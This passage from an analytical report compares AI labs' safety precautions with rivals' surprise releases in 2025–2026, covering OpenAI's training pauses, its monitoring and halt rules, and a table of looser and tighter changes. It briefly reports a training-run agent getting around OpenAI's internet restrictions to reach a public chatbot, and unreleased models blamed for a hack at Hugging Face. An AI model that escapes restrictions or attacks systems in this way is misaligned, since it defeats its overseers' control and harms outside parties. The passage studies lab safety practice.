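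Concern about what the models could do to computer systems explains these measures. K3 appeared a week after GPT-5.6 had gone public, too late to have caused them, but it did give critics an argument. David Sacks, the White House's former AI adviser, called K3 "concerning" and wrote, "This is how you lose the AI race." He argued that other countries would ignore American rules while American companies obeyed them. Of all these episodes, this is the clearest example of someone using a surprise release to argue directly against a safety measure. There is no record that his argument prevailed. In the following week, the administration directed its public response at Moonshot and Chinese models, and OpenAI was about to slow down by its own choice.

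### OpenAI's pauses

On 18 August 2026, a month after K3, OpenAI announced that it had stopped reinforcement-learning training for two weeks on the latest models it planned to release. Its largest planned run was still on hold. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) gives two causes. One was an incident involving Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) describes the incident as a hack for which unreleased models were responsible. The other cause was early evidence that a coming model, Astra, might reach the "Critical" level of cyber ability in OpenAI's framework. At that level, safeguards must be in place during development as well as at release.

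Under the new precautions, monitoring the models' activity and reasoning used about 20% as much computing as the work being monitored. If staff can't rule out a false alarm within 30 minutes of a serious alert, they are supposed to halt the activity. In the race models, a precaution counts only if it slows a lab down, and these plainly did, just after the lead over Chinese labs had shrunk.

The next pause is a better test of whether caution gave way, because it came just after Meta's Muse took first place from ChatGPT on the US iPhone chart on 18 September. On 20 September an agent in one of OpenAI's training runs got around the company's internet restrictions and reached a public chatbot, and OpenAI stopped training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models (IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026)). It resumed on 1 October, after 11 days, according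 to Radar Digital's *OpenAI resumes AI training with internet blocked* (2026).

That evidence is limited, because the pause did little to hurt OpenAI in its competition with Muse. The two were competing for people's phones that week, and ChatGPT kept running throughout. An 11-day gap in training delays models due in the following months.

OpenAI tightened its rules further that autumn:

- On 1 September it confirmed that Astra had reached the Critical level, the first of its models to do so, and that release would need stronger safeguards.
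- On 28 September, in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, it argued that labs should have to write structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement-learning run.
- On 23 October, Campbell (2026), in *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training*, reported that it would end internet access during such training.
- On 16 November it announced that METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire would assess its models and safeguards from inside the company.
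- On 18 November it published separate safeguards for research, internal use and outside release. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表* (2026) reported that OpenAI could stop a research job's output within 35 seconds of an order.

METR's inclusion on that list is a marked change from April 2025, when it complained of having too little time. Only its published assessments will show whether it now gets enough.

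Mills's report of 24 November gives the staff's view. More than two dozen sources told her that Anthropic and OpenAI had unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones, and that the companies had struggled to make them safe enough to release. Some insiders wanted to keep future models internal, and others wanted to stop training them. OpenAI replied that its new requirements could slow releases. Anthropic said it had delayed the early training of a recent model to improve security, and that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe."

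Anthropic's remark points to a weakness in judging caution only at release. The Hugging Face incident and the September escape both involved models that the public had never used. A lab could hold back every model for a year, score perfectly on testing time and safety reports, and still cause this kind of harm. Several of Mills's sources also feared that executives would eventually choose profit, which can't yet be checked against a record.

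### Viral moments, rivalry and incidents

The table sorts the main changes by what most likely set them off. "Looser" and "tighter" describe the precaution, whatever the company's reasons.

| Change | Direction | Nearest surprise beforehand | Most likely trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing cut to days at OpenAI, reported April 2025 | Looser | R1, three months | General rivalry, since at least May 2024 |
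| Deep Research launched 23 days before its safety report | Looser | R1 sell-off, six days | Possibly the viral moment |
| OpenAI's looser image rules, March 2025 | Looser | R1, two months | OpenAI's own product decision |
| OpenAI's adjustment clause, April 2025 | Looser | R1, three months | General rivalry |
| Sora's copyright and likeness rules, October 2025 | Tighter | Sora's own success, days | The viral moment |
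| Anthropic drops its unconditional pause, February 2026 | Looser | None close | General rivalry and weak regulation |
| Government limits on GPT-5.6, June 2026 | Tighter | None close | Fear of the models' cyber abilities |
| OpenAI's August 2026 pause | Tighter | K3, one month | Internal incident and Astra's abilities |
| OpenAI's September 2026 pause | Tighter | Muse passing ChatGPT, two days | Internal incident |

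Deep Research is the only case in which a weaker precaution came just after a surprise release, and OpenAI demonstrably skipped only timely disclosure. Safety promises and testing times eroded slowly, and companies attributed this to competitors in general. Stricter measures mostly came quickly, after something went wrong or a model proved more dangerous than expected.

This sorting could understate the effect of surprise releases. R1 might have intensified general rivalry by convincing executives that leads were shorter than they had believed, and any loosening that resulted would have appeared months later with no visible link to the app. If so, loosening should have sped up after January 2025. GPT-4o's week of tests and Anthropic's footnote came before that date and OpenAI's clause came after it, but three examples are too few to measure a change of pace.

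The record is also lopsided, because companies publish posts when they pause training but not when they cut testers' time from two months to a week. The public knows about OpenAI's shorter tests because eight people talked to a newspaper. Some labs may have cut tests after K3 or Muse without anyone talking, and OpenAI's tightening, which the company documented well, doesn't show what those labs did.
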